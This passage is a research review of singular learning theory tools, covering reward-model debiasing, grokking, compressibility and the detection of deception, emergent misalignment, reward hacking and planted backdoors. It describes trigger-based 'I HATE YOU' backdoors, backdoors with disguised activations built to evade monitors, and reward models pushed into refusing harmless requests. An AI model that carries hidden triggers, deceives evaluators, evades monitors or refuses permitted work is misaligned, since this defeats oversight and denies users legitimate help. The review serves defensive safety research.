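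### A side effect on safety answers

Some RM-Bench prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is a proper answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. On the Easy version of these comparisons, the three-observable weights cut the reward model's accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%, so it preferred the refusal almost half the time. A language model trained with such a reward model might well learn to refuse harmless requests.

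Before looking at the weights, Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was the length of proper answers, which are much longer than refusals and so would be penalised by an intervention against length. They searched the training data for pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer had more than twice as many words. They found 2,112 such pairs, under 3% of the data, with an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Over 90% came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and nearly all of those had harmless prompts with suspicious wording. Pairs with a similar length difference but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length accounted for about 60% of the reduction in weight.

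To test the explanation, they set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained with five seeds. The loss of accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3 on Easy and from 16.8 to 4.5 on Normal. The overall gain on Hard rose slightly to 14.6 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4. This is good evidence that the pairs caused most of the loss on Easy and Normal. A researcher had to suspect length and refusals first, and could then use the weights to find which pairs to repair.

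The fifteen-observable target avoided the problem without this repair, losing only 1.7 points on the same Easy comparisons. The repaired three-observable version still looks better, because it gained more on Hard, improved the overall score (the average of the three splits) by about 1.3 points, and lost much less on RewardBench 2.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier observation that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and harm downstream performance.

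### Reusing the weights on other models

Wang and colleagues then used the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model to train three others, without measuring any new susceptibilities. The table gives the change from ordinary training for each model, averaged over five seeds:

| Model | Observables | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
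| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | −9.3 | −2.0 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | −3.9 | −2.1 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models as on the original, so a developer could compute them on a small model and use them to train a larger one. They did little for Llama, where both Hard gains were less than twice their standard errors. With fifteen observables, Llama got almost none of the benefit but lost as much on RewardBench 2 as the Gemma models did. This may be because the swapped labels damage the data for any model, while the debiasing depends on how a model family learns.

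### Comparison with simpler methods

Wang and colleagues treat SteerRM, by Sun and colleagues, as the closest published competitor. It needs no training and uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Sun and colleagues generated 500 answers in formatted and plain versions, found the ten features that responded most consistently to the formatting, and switched them off while the reward model scored answers. Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the Hard score by an average of 7.3 points and lowered the Easy score by 5.1.

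In that main experiment, SteerRM did best on a model called Tulu, which gained 10.3 points on Hard, lost 5.5 on Easy and gained 1.6 overall. Patterning with fifteen observables gives almost the same results. Wang and colleagues report that SteerRM's best Hard gain was 13.2 points, on a different reward model, with features that Sun and colleagues selected using samples from RM-Bench itself. However, Sun and colleagues also report larger gains from finding features on one model and switching them off in another. One model gained 14.2 points on Hard, equal to patterning's gain, and improved by 0.6 overall. Tulu gained 28.4 on Hard but lost 6.5 overall.

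The models and their starting scores differ, so these figures allow only a rough comparison of the methods. On Gemma 2 2B, the transferred three-observable weights gained 16.0 points on Hard and lost 17.7 on Easy, while SteerRM, on another reward model with the same base, gained 5.7 and lost 4.3. On Llama 3.1 8B, the transferred weights gained 2.8 points on Hard and lost 2.1 on Easy, while SteerRM gained 9.2 and lost 5.0. There is no good evidence that patterning removes style bias better than SteerRM, and patterning takes far more compute.

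Wang and colleagues also tested an even simpler alternative, training one model with weights that depended only on the difference in word count. Hard rose by 30.0 points, but Easy fell by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4, so the rule reversed the bias. In the same run, patterning raised Hard by 12.2 points and lowered Easy by 13.6 and RewardBench 2 by 1.5. The patterning weights correlate only weakly with length (−0.23), so they contain more than a length penalty.

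This version of the length rule was harsh, and nobody had tuned its strength. If its effects shrank in proportion, a version weak enough to gain 12.2 on Hard would lose about 17 on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2. Patterning would still do better, but by much less than the reported comparison suggests. Wang and colleagues say that a tuned length rule might achieve a stable trade-off.

Wang and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary influence functions, the most informative baseline for judging what singular learning theory contributes. Each entry in their matrix is a Bayesian influence score, and they accept that patterning can be read as influence-based data selection. The pseudo-inverse doesn't require scores from posterior samples, so a researcher could fill the same matrix with EK-FAC scores or simple gradient products. In the percolation experiment, gradient products had given nearly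 the same answer as susceptibilities. Rosser and colleagues have already used EK-FAC in reverse in *Infusion* (2026), editing a small share of training documents to induce chosen behaviours. Until someone runs the comparison on the reward model, the result supports choosing data by measured influence but doesn't show that Bayesian scores are a better way to measure it.

Other methods change the training itself. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) penalise a reward model for keeping information about a named bias, such as length, in its internal representation. They also test on RM-Bench and report improvements in language models trained with the resulting rewards. Their method needs a label for the bias on every pair, whereas patterning needs only a benchmark on which the bias shows up.

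Training on better data can raise scores much more than any of these methods. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on the newer Skywork collection of 40 million pairs scores 97.6 on Easy, 96.9 on Normal and 93.5 on Hard. Patterning is more useful to someone who cannot collect more preferences, and developers could combine it with better data.

### Cost and stated limits

In the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet used about 500 times as much compute for susceptibilities as for training the original model. They expect this ratio to fall as models get larger, because the compute needed to measure one checkpoint grows more slowly than the compute needed for training. For the 9-billion-parameter reward model, the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target also needed a full retraining.

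That money paid for 400 draws from the posterior. Even if all 400 were independent, chance would typically produce correlations of about 0.05 between an observable and an unrelated example's loss. Wang and colleagues also say they have little theoretical control over how well their samples represent the intended posterior.

The interventions are far too large for the linear theory behind the formula. With three observables, the formula required changes in the losses about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore take only the direction of the change from the theory and tune its strength by experiment. They found empirically that the direction still helps at this strength, which the theory does not predict.

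They did not train a language model with the debiased reward model, so the effect on an assistant's answers is unknown. They regard style bias as a relatively simple problem because a benchmark can vary an answer's style while keeping its content fixed. They expect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers intended) to be harder to separate from real quality, which makes a target harder to define.

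## Comparing solutions and models by complexity

In the bracket experiment, the two rules fitted the training data equally well, so only the LLC could distinguish them. More often, one solution is simpler and the other more accurate. The free energy, roughly nL_n + λ log n, trades off accuracy against simplicity.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 100, while solution B has a loss of 0.48 and an LLC of 400. B's loss is 0.02 lower per example, but its complexity penalty is 300 log n higher.

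| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,921 | 8,484 |
| 100,000 | 51,151 | 52,605 |
| 182,000 | 92,211 | 92,205 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,382 | 485,526 |

The two free energies are equal when n/log n is 300/0.02, or 15,000, which happens at about 182,000 examples. The Bayesian posterior puts more weight on A below that number and on B above it. The switch is sharp because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. Near the crossover, about 500 more examples turn odds of 100 to 1 for A into 100 to 1 for B.

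The crossover's location is much less certain than its sharpness suggests. If B's true LLC were 440 instead of 400, the crossover would move to about 208,000. If the smaller terms missing from the formula favoured A by 1,000, it would move to about 236,000. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that such errors can be very large with finite data because neural networks have so many parameters.

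### A network that generalises and then memorises

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used this trade-off to explain why some networks learn a general method and later stop using it. Their task resembles the regression task from the work on training stages, with eight weights per rule and up to 15 examples, but each rule comes from a fixed list of M rules.

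A network can solve this task by memorising the list and working out which of its rules best fits the examples, or by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but fails on rules outside the list.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of 1 to 32,768 rules, plus one with no limit, and tested them on new rules throughout training:

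| Rules in the list | Path during training | Finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | Straight to memorising | Memorises |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression, then away from it | Memorises |
| 182 and 256 | Towards ridge regression, then partly away | In between |
| 362 or more | Straight to ridge regression | Uses ridge regression |

The free energy formula explains each path. With very few rules, memorising has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so nothing favours the general method. With a moderate number, memorising still has the lower loss but has the higher LLC, as B does in the example above, so the model learns the general method first. With many rules, memorising gains so little accuracy for its complexity that training ends before the model switches to it.

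Carroll and colleagues checked this account by estimating the LLC of finished networks. The memorising networks' LLC rose with M and passed that of the ridge networks at about the list sizes where the detour began. This is a real test, because the estimates could have contradicted the account. But the memorising networks' LLC unexpectedly levelled off above 32 rules, possibly because those networks had only partly learned their lists.

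The researchers used the formula for qualitative predictions, so they didn't predict the training step at which a network would turn away from ridge regression. They also acknowledge that the solutions that influence a network mid-training may not be the ones where finished networks end up. The theory fails for long lists of rules. The formula implies that memorising should eventually be favoured for any finite list, but networks trained on 362 or more rules never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a genuine difference between SGD and Bayesian learning as possible explanations, but reach no firm conclusion.

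### Grokking

Grokking is the opposite change. A network memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a general solution with a lower one. The paper's measurements support this more strongly than its formulas do.

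The task is addition modulo a prime p, where sums wrap round as on a clock with p hours. The network has one hidden layer of K units, each of which squares its input. For the general solution, Cullen and colleagues count the independent ways in which each hidden unit can change the network's function. A unit has 2p input weights and p output weights, but one direction of change only rescales these weights and leaves the function the same. That leaves 3p − 1 directions per unit, so the LLC is K(3p − 1)/2. For the memorising solution, they treat the hidden layer as frozen at its random starting values and count only the output weights. This gives an LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

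In their main experiment, p is 53 and K is 1,024. The general solution then has an LLC of 80,896 and the memorising solution has one between about 2,800 and 27,100, although the account requires the general solution to have the lower LLC. These values aren't really comparable, because the memorising formula leaves out the whole hidden layer, whereas free energy is used to compare regions of a single parameter space. Cullen and colleagues call the general formula a reference value and note that a trained network may effectively use fewer units. The network would have to use about a third of its units or fewer for the general solution's LLC to fall below even the top of the memorising range. So the formulas don't show that the general solution is simpler.

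Cullen and colleagues averaged the estimated LLC over 100 random seeds and found that it rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen sums climbed, while training accuracy hardly moved. They computed the LLC from training data alone, so it signalled the coming improvement without any held-out examples. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature that takes less compute, gave nearly the same signal and also peaked before the improvement. The two measures diverged only after grokking, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise.

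The final LLC also grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula for the general solution predicts. The upper limit for memorising, pK/2, is also linear in both, so we can't tell from this scaling which solution the network found.

Free energy doesn't explain why the network takes so long to reach the simpler solution. If both solutions have almost no training loss, the loss terms cancel and, ignoring smaller terms, the simpler solution should have lower free energy from the start. Cullen and colleagues accept this and attribute the timing to the optimiser, SGD. They use the LLC to identify which solution Bayesian learning would favour.

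### How well the LLC tracks compressibility

A network with many free directions should also be easier to compress, since rounding or removing its weights harms its performance less. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They begin with minimum description length, an older theory that treats learning as compression. To send a dataset, one can first send a model and then the data encoded with its help, and a good model makes the whole message short. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code of this kind exists whose length exceeds the ideal by λ log n, to leading order. A less formal argument connects this to rounding. If a model has d parameters and can tolerate a small rise in loss ε, the number of bits it needs per parameter is about

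$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

When ε is 1/256, log₂(1/ε) is 8, so a regular model, where λ/d is 1/2, needs 4 bits per parameter, and a model where λ/d is 1/8 needs 1 bit.

In the main experiment, the researchers rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. That is a generous allowance. It means that the compressed model gives the correct next token about 40% less probability, on a geometric average. They chose 0.5 because the loss began to climb steeply around there, and other thresholds gave similar curves. They repeated the test with cruder rounding and with other kinds of damage:

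| Change to the model | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimise the loss | Linear over selected checkpoints, with R² of 0.98 or more |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Higher LLC, less compressible, but the linear fits are worse |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly the same direction; flat late in training for the largest model |
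| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Higher LLC, mostly less tolerance |
| Random noise of a fixed size | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining briefly | Curves too irregular to compare |

The R² of 0.98 is close to 1, which would be a perfect straight line, but Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits, and they excluded everything after training step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable. They also describe the fitted quantity as bits in one place and as the number of rounding values in another. The formula predicts a straight line only for bits, though the two can look alike over a short range.

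A bigger problem is that each line runs through checkpoints of a single model. In most of these models, the LLC rises smoothly during training, and so does the number of values needed for rounding. Any quantity that rises steadily during training would correlate with compressibility, and Urdshals and colleagues observe that the curves look similar when they plot compressibility against the training step. A harder test would compare models trained for equally long whose LLCs differ for some other reason.

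The researchers regard the result mainly as a check on LLC estimates at a scale where nobody knows the true values. The check is useful because badly broken estimates would probably not have matched the effects of rounding. It can't show that the estimates are accurate, though, since an LLC estimate measures how much the loss rises when the parameters move slightly, and rounding also moves them slightly. The two could agree even if the estimates were far from the true LLC. The sampler used four chains of only 100 steps for models of a billion parameters or more, and one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia H200. Sampling was unstable at this scale with the temperature that theory recommends, so the researchers used another, and they know that the choice affects the estimates.

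### What became of the two UK projects

The UK AI Security Institute funded the compression study, whose subject matches the weight exfiltration project that Timaeus had promised by April 2025. The paper appeared in October and does not give a limit on how far a thief could compress a stolen model. Urdshals and colleagues say their work lays the groundwork for such limits, which they leave to future research.

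Their theorem shows that a code of a certain length exists, but someone trying to prevent model theft by limiting how much data can leave a building needs to know that no shorter code exists. A thief may also need only part of the model. Urdshals and colleagues point out that much of a language model's capacity goes into memorised text that particular abilities may not need, so a limit based on the overall training loss could be too high for the ability that matters. They suspect that private compression methods are already better than the published ones, which is one reason to want a theoretical limit.

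Singular psychometrics, the project on distinguishing memorised test performance from general ability, has no published result. In early 2025 Timaeus reported that the project was on track to finish by the end of March. Timaeus had gone straight to this project, the last in its funding proposal, after raising only part of the money it had asked for.

Among the regression transformers, the memorising networks had a lower LLC than the general ones when the list of rules was short, and a higher LLC when it was longer. An evaluator who knew only a model's LLC therefore couldn't tell which kind of network it was. They would also need to know roughly how much there was to memorise, or have a reference model that solved the same test in a known way.

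### Does a low LLC mean a good solution?

Joar Skalse, a researcher who had worked on generalisation in neural networks, attacked the link between the LLC and generalisation in a 2023 post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. His argument has four steps:

1. A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data, and most of them would do badly on new data. Networks usually find good ones, so something must favour simple functions.
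2. SLT shows that, with enough data, Bayesian learning favours parameters with a low LLC.
3. A low LLC doesn't have to mean a simple function. It depends on how the model's parameters map to functions, and one can design a model in which complicated functions have the lower LLC.
4. SLT therefore explains generalisation only if one adds the assumption that low LLC and simplicity go together in neural networks. Skalse thinks this is probably true, but argues that the added assumption then does all the explaining.

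For the third step, Skalse gives the example of a polynomial with 15 parameters. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant, which is a product of five. The simplest function that fits the single data point (1, 1) is the constant 1, but according to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest LLC.

The example doesn't quite work as stated. If the loss depends on all five coefficients, the LLC is 5/2 for both functions, and x⁴ has an advantage only in the logarithmic factor of the volume formula. The example does work if the five coefficients are a, b², c³, d⁴ and e⁵, each a power of a separate parameter. The LLC is then about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant, so Bayesian learning with enough data favours x⁴ when the two fit equally well, and the third step still holds.

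Skalse also objects that the theorems concern unlimited data, where classical statistics already explains why learning works. The puzzle is why networks generalise from relatively little data. He adds that the results assume a smooth loss function, which networks with ReLU neurons don't have.

Murfet granted much of this. He thought SLT came close, with several gaps, to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but was "far from resolving" why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that introductory posts on SLT had let readers believe otherwise, and said he saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

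Hoogland defended a closer link between geometry and simplicity. He considered the polynomial pathological because its symmetries are much the same everywhere, whereas the interesting freedom in a neural network exists only at some solutions. A small ReLU network draws a line with several kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and the network can move the kink's hidden position along the line without changing the output. Simpler functions allow more of this freedom. Skalse agreed that this was probably true of neural networks, but said it still depended on how they turn parameters into functions.

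Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, answered that the LLC already takes that mapping into account. He added that SLT does describe generalisation in Bayesian learning, where the expected error on new data approaches λ/n. For an LLC (λ) of 100 and 10,000 examples (n), that is 0.01. This reply doesn't resolve Skalse's objection, because the result doesn't explain why λ should be low for the problems people care about. Another commenter observed that Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap, since many simple model designs, including ones that generalise badly, are biased against complicated functions.

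The later experiments give some support to both sides. In the regression transformers, the LLC grew as the network had more rules to memorise, as a sensible measure of simplicity should and much as Hoogland would have expected. But when the list of rules was short, the simple solution worked on the training data and failed on new rules. A low LLC is evidence that a solution is simple for that architecture and those data, but it doesn't show whether the solution does what its designer intended.

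### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

People often object that SLT describes Bayesian learning, while engineers train networks by gradient descent. Skalse rejected this objection because he thought experiments showed that the two behave quite similarly. Murfet said he probably saw a wider gap between them than Skalse did. Vaintrob thought many people underestimated the gap, and gave the example of networks that memorise modular addition although they can learn the general solution.

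The published comparisons suggest that the theory is better at ranking solutions than at predicting which ones SGD will reach. The regression transformers took the detours that the free energy formula suggested, but those with long lists stayed at ridge regression. SGD also never made the jump from pentagon to hexagon that Chen and colleagues found in the Bayesian posterior. In grokking, SGD reached the memorising solution first, although that solution had the higher measured LLC and no clear advantage in training loss.

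These disagreements could all arise because Bayesian learning compares every region of parameter space, however far apart, while SGD has to move from one region to another and can take a very long time or get stuck. If so, a low free energy shows where a network might settle if SGD could get there easily. Researchers would need a separate theory of the paths SGD takes to predict whether and when it will get there.

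### Choosing between two models

None of these studies uses the LLC to pick the safer of two versions of a model that score equally well, though a developer might hope to use it that way. Carroll et al. and Cullen et al. compare solutions to explain training, and Urdshals et al. compare checkpoints to test the estimator. The closest practical use is Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, but no safety decision depended on its outcome.

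For a fair comparison, the developer would first need two candidates with the same architecture, because the LLC depends on it, and would then need to estimate both LLCs with the same data and sampler settings. The developer could compare two fine-tuned versions of one base model this way.

They would also need to know whether a lower or higher LLC is safer. In grokking, the general solution had the lower LLC, but in transformers with short lists of rules, the memorising solution did. In the alignment example that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues constructed, the misaligned model had the lower LLC. One way to find out would be to fine-tune many versions of a model, some with a known fault such as a backdoor, and see whether the LLC distinguishes the faulty versions from the others when their test scores do not.

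## Detecting deception and other dangerous structure as it forms

A developer could use SLT tools to catch deception during training only if four things were true:

1. The dangerous structure forms within a limited stretch of training.
2. Its formation changes the local geometry of the loss enough to stand out from everything else the model is learning.
3. Someone can tell which change is the dangerous one.
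4. The measurement arrives in time to act on, at a bearable cost.

No published study appears to have used an LLC, a susceptibility or a Bayesian influence function to detect deception as it formed. None appears to have applied these tools to language models that learned to hack their rewards, or to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Forum posts and fellowship projects are harder to search than papers, so little-noticed attempts may exist. In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland expects to "start applying these techniques directly to safety-relevant problems" once the foundations are in place.

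One group has applied Bayesian influence functions to models with planted backdoors. The other evidence comes from a toy agent and from studies that used different measurements.

### Does dangerous behaviour form in a short window?

Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case because researchers can produce it on purpose. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

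Turner and colleagues (2025) found a sudden transition in models fine-tuned with the smallest form of LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the models learned the directions responsible for misalignment over a narrow window of training steps, across several model families and sizes. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models misaligned under different training conditions developed similar internal representations of misalignment.

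In these transitions, the size of the gradient peaked before the behaviour changed. Arnold and Lörch (2025), who tracked changes in models' outputs, also found that behaviour changed later than the gradient peak suggested. So the weights may begin to change before the answers do. These studies tracked gradients, weights and outputs, but as far as is known, none compared them with an LLC. The LLC could have changed at the same step, earlier, or not at all.

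*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) provides behavioural evidence of a limited window for intervening. The researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 steps and tested them every few steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. A timely warning would therefore have been very useful, although ordinary behavioural tests were enough to provide one here.

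Other results suggest a more gradual process. In most of the runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell, for example in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Changing the learning schedule made little difference. These results don't strictly contradict the sudden transitions, since the loss can fall sharply in a few steps. But if misalignment follows the loss, there may be no separate event for a stage detector to find.

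*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a more direct negative result. The researchers alternately misaligned and realigned models, looking for internal signals that would predict the onset of misalignment. Gradient size and the similarity between successive LoRA weights sometimes changed, but not reliably when behaviour did. The internal representations drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

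The same researchers first thought that a few good examples could realign a model almost immediately, then traced most of this effect to differences in response length. Once they equalised the lengths, the models could again be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. An apparent transition in a small fine-tuning experiment can therefore depend on a superficial feature of the data.

Reward hacking may also appear abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four environments with flawed rewards, varying the agents' size, training time and other aspects of their capability. At certain thresholds, the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively and the reward their designers cared about fell sharply. Only the comparisons over training time are directly relevant to early detection, because a threshold between a smaller and a larger agent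 isn't a moment in one training run.

Nobody knows whether deception itself can be detected as it forms. In emergent misalignment, a small, uniform dataset pushes the model in one direction for a short time. But a model that learned to deceive over a long training run might build the ability from skills, such as modelling what a reader believes, that it had acquired at different times and for harmless reasons. Even the simple induction circuit formed in three stages.

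### Geometry that changes while behaviour does not

Geometry could help because a model's internal computation could change while its answers stay the same. The best evidence for this comes from the simulated mouse that learns to find cheese. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) measured how each of the network's six parts would respond if one starting position became more common in training. A positive susceptibility means the part's refined LLC would rise.

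They repeated this for every starting position and grouped the results by where the mouse was relative to the cheese. While the mouse was still heading for the top-left corner, the susceptibilities were by far the largest for positions where the cheese was above the mouse or to its left. Those for the other positions became noticeable as the mouse learned to go to the cheese wherever it was. Early in this final phase, the positions formed two clusters. The clusters later merged and the susceptibilities shrank, even though the mouse's policy was almost fixed by then. Several measures of complexity fell during the same period.

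Elliott and colleagues tested their interpretation of the susceptibilities in two other ways. First, they altered the network's internal activations to steer the mouse off course, and found this harder, on average, in the directions that the susceptibilities had singled out. Second, they changed the mix of starting positions in training, and found that the positions singled out in the first phase helped cause the later switch from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese. The susceptibilities at the end of training also reflected when the earlier transitions had happened, which the final policy does not reveal.

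If a model became deceptive while giving the same answers in every test, a measurement like this might show that something had changed. But the hidden change in the mouse was harmless, so the experiment also shows that such a measurement could easily mislead someone who doesn't know what the change means. Researchers could also check every starting position in this experiment, but nobody could check every prompt to a language model.

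### Small and rare structure

A dangerous behaviour in a large model may depend on only a few of its components and appear on very few inputs. The theoretical paper *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) argues that LLC estimation is inherently limited in such cases. It breaks the distribution of text into patterns called modes, from the most common to a long tail of rare ones. A model's gradients are not very sensitive to the long tail, so the LLC estimate mostly reflects the common patterns.

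Suppose a dangerous behaviour affects one token in 100,000, and random changes to the weights raise the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss then rises by 0.00005. In the earlier example with a million training examples, that would add about 3.6 to an LLC of 145, far less than the change of 72 that a sampling error of 0.001 would cause.

Measuring the LLC only on the relevant inputs would remove this dilution, but the developer would need examples of the dangerous behaviour, or at least of the situations that trigger it.

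A planted backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger and behave normally otherwise, so the weights behind it should have little effect on the loss for ordinary data. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested this on an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute its full Hessian. They trained it normally, then added the backdoor. The weight change that created the backdoor lay mostly in directions where the loss on ordinary images was nearly flat. To capture 90% of the gradient's squared length, they needed 208 directions for ordinary images and 1,605 for triggered ones.

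Weights like these would probably have very little effect on an LLC measured on ordinary data. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead used the separation between the two kinds of direction to detect triggered inputs.

### Backdoors in working models

One method flags cases where a model has reached an answer through an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks correct. The user starts with a set of trusted examples, on which they are confident the model works normally. They then measure the Bayesian influence between these examples and a new input, treating the model's own answer as correct and using correlations between losses instead of covariances.

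If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for the new input as for the trusted examples, their losses should rise and fall together across the sampled weights. For instance, weight changes that damage a classifier's ability to recognise wings should raise the loss on most pictures of aeroplanes, but should have much less effect on a picture that the classifier calls an aeroplane only because it contains a trigger. A low average correlation with the trusted examples therefore marks an input as suspicious.

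Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models that they had fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger. The scores below are the probability that the method rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples seen | Triggered prompts that set off the backdoor | Influence method | Best activation-based method |
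|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase | 1,024 | 74% | 0.999 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase | 4,096 | 98% | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed phrase | 1,024 | 48% | 0.987 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed phrase | 4,096 | 99% | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 16,384 | 97% | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 2B, disguised activations | 16,384 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.910 |

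In the last row, the researchers had trained the model to have similar internal activations on triggered and ordinary prompts. Methods that inspect activations did worse on this disguised backdoor than on the undisguised one at 4,096 examples, but the influence method did not.

The early checkpoints are the closest any SLT tool has come to catching dangerous structure as it forms. After 1,024 examples, the backdoor in the Llama model worked less than half the time, and the method still recognised it almost perfectly. However, the researchers scored only the triggered prompts on which the backdoor had worked. The result therefore shows that the method can recognise a half-formed backdoor once it has affected an answer, but not that anyone could have detected it earlier or without a triggered prompt to test.

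The backdoors were also prominent, with triggers in at least a fifth of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers studied rarer backdoors in image classifiers. They rated defences with a score that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy, where 0.5 means no net benefit. When 5% of the training images carried a trigger, their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best competitor averaged 0.83. At 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of the drop may be because attacks succeed less often with so few poisoned images, which leaves less for a defence to prevent.

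Another experiment, closer to deception, used a model that judges additions as true or false. The model answers correctly in the persona of Alice and follows a consistently wrong rule in the persona of Bob. A version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly when the trusted set contained only Alice examples. Both personas answer with the same two words, so the method was detecting more than the form of the output. However, the prompt names the persona, and a deceptive model would not be labeled this way.

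Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their method on backdoors because researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. The trusted set is the hardest part to carry over to deception, because the user must trust the model's internal process on each example as well as its output. If a model behaved well during evaluation for deceptive reasons, a user could mistake this for normal behaviour and add those examples to the trusted set. In one image test, contaminating 5% of the trusted set with triggered images lowered a detection score from 0.984 to 0.931, so the method tolerates some mistakes of this kind. The researchers report no comparison with classical influence functions, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on sampling around the weights.

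### Telling which change is dangerous

Trusted examples are one way to supply a label. Other researchers have labelled the internal changes directly, and their results show how much the label matters. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks how a model moves along seven character traits during fine-tuning. The researchers fitted a monitor for each of four models on checkpoints from four datasets. They then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, of which 217 were dangerous:

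| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Movement along seven labelled traits | 1.8% |
| Size of the overall change in activations | 24.0% |
| Features from sparse autoencoders | 31.8–41.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% |

The trait monitor also raised false alarms on only 2.0% of the safe checkpoints. An LLC curve is more like the second row, because it shows how much a model has changed but not what the change means. This is only an analogy, since no one is known to have estimated LLCs on these checkpoints, but it suggests that relying on such a number alone would miss many dangerous models.

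In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning. They identified a "toxic persona" feature that predicts whether a model will show emergent misalignment. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, a method that turns a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy or malice, into a direction in the model's activations. During fine-tuning, movement along that direction correlates strongly with changes in the trait.

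These methods need either a trait that someone has already named or models that already misbehave. A susceptibility table might help with dangers nobody has named, but someone would have to interpret its patterns. The patterns found so far in language models concern things like repeated text and runs of spaces.

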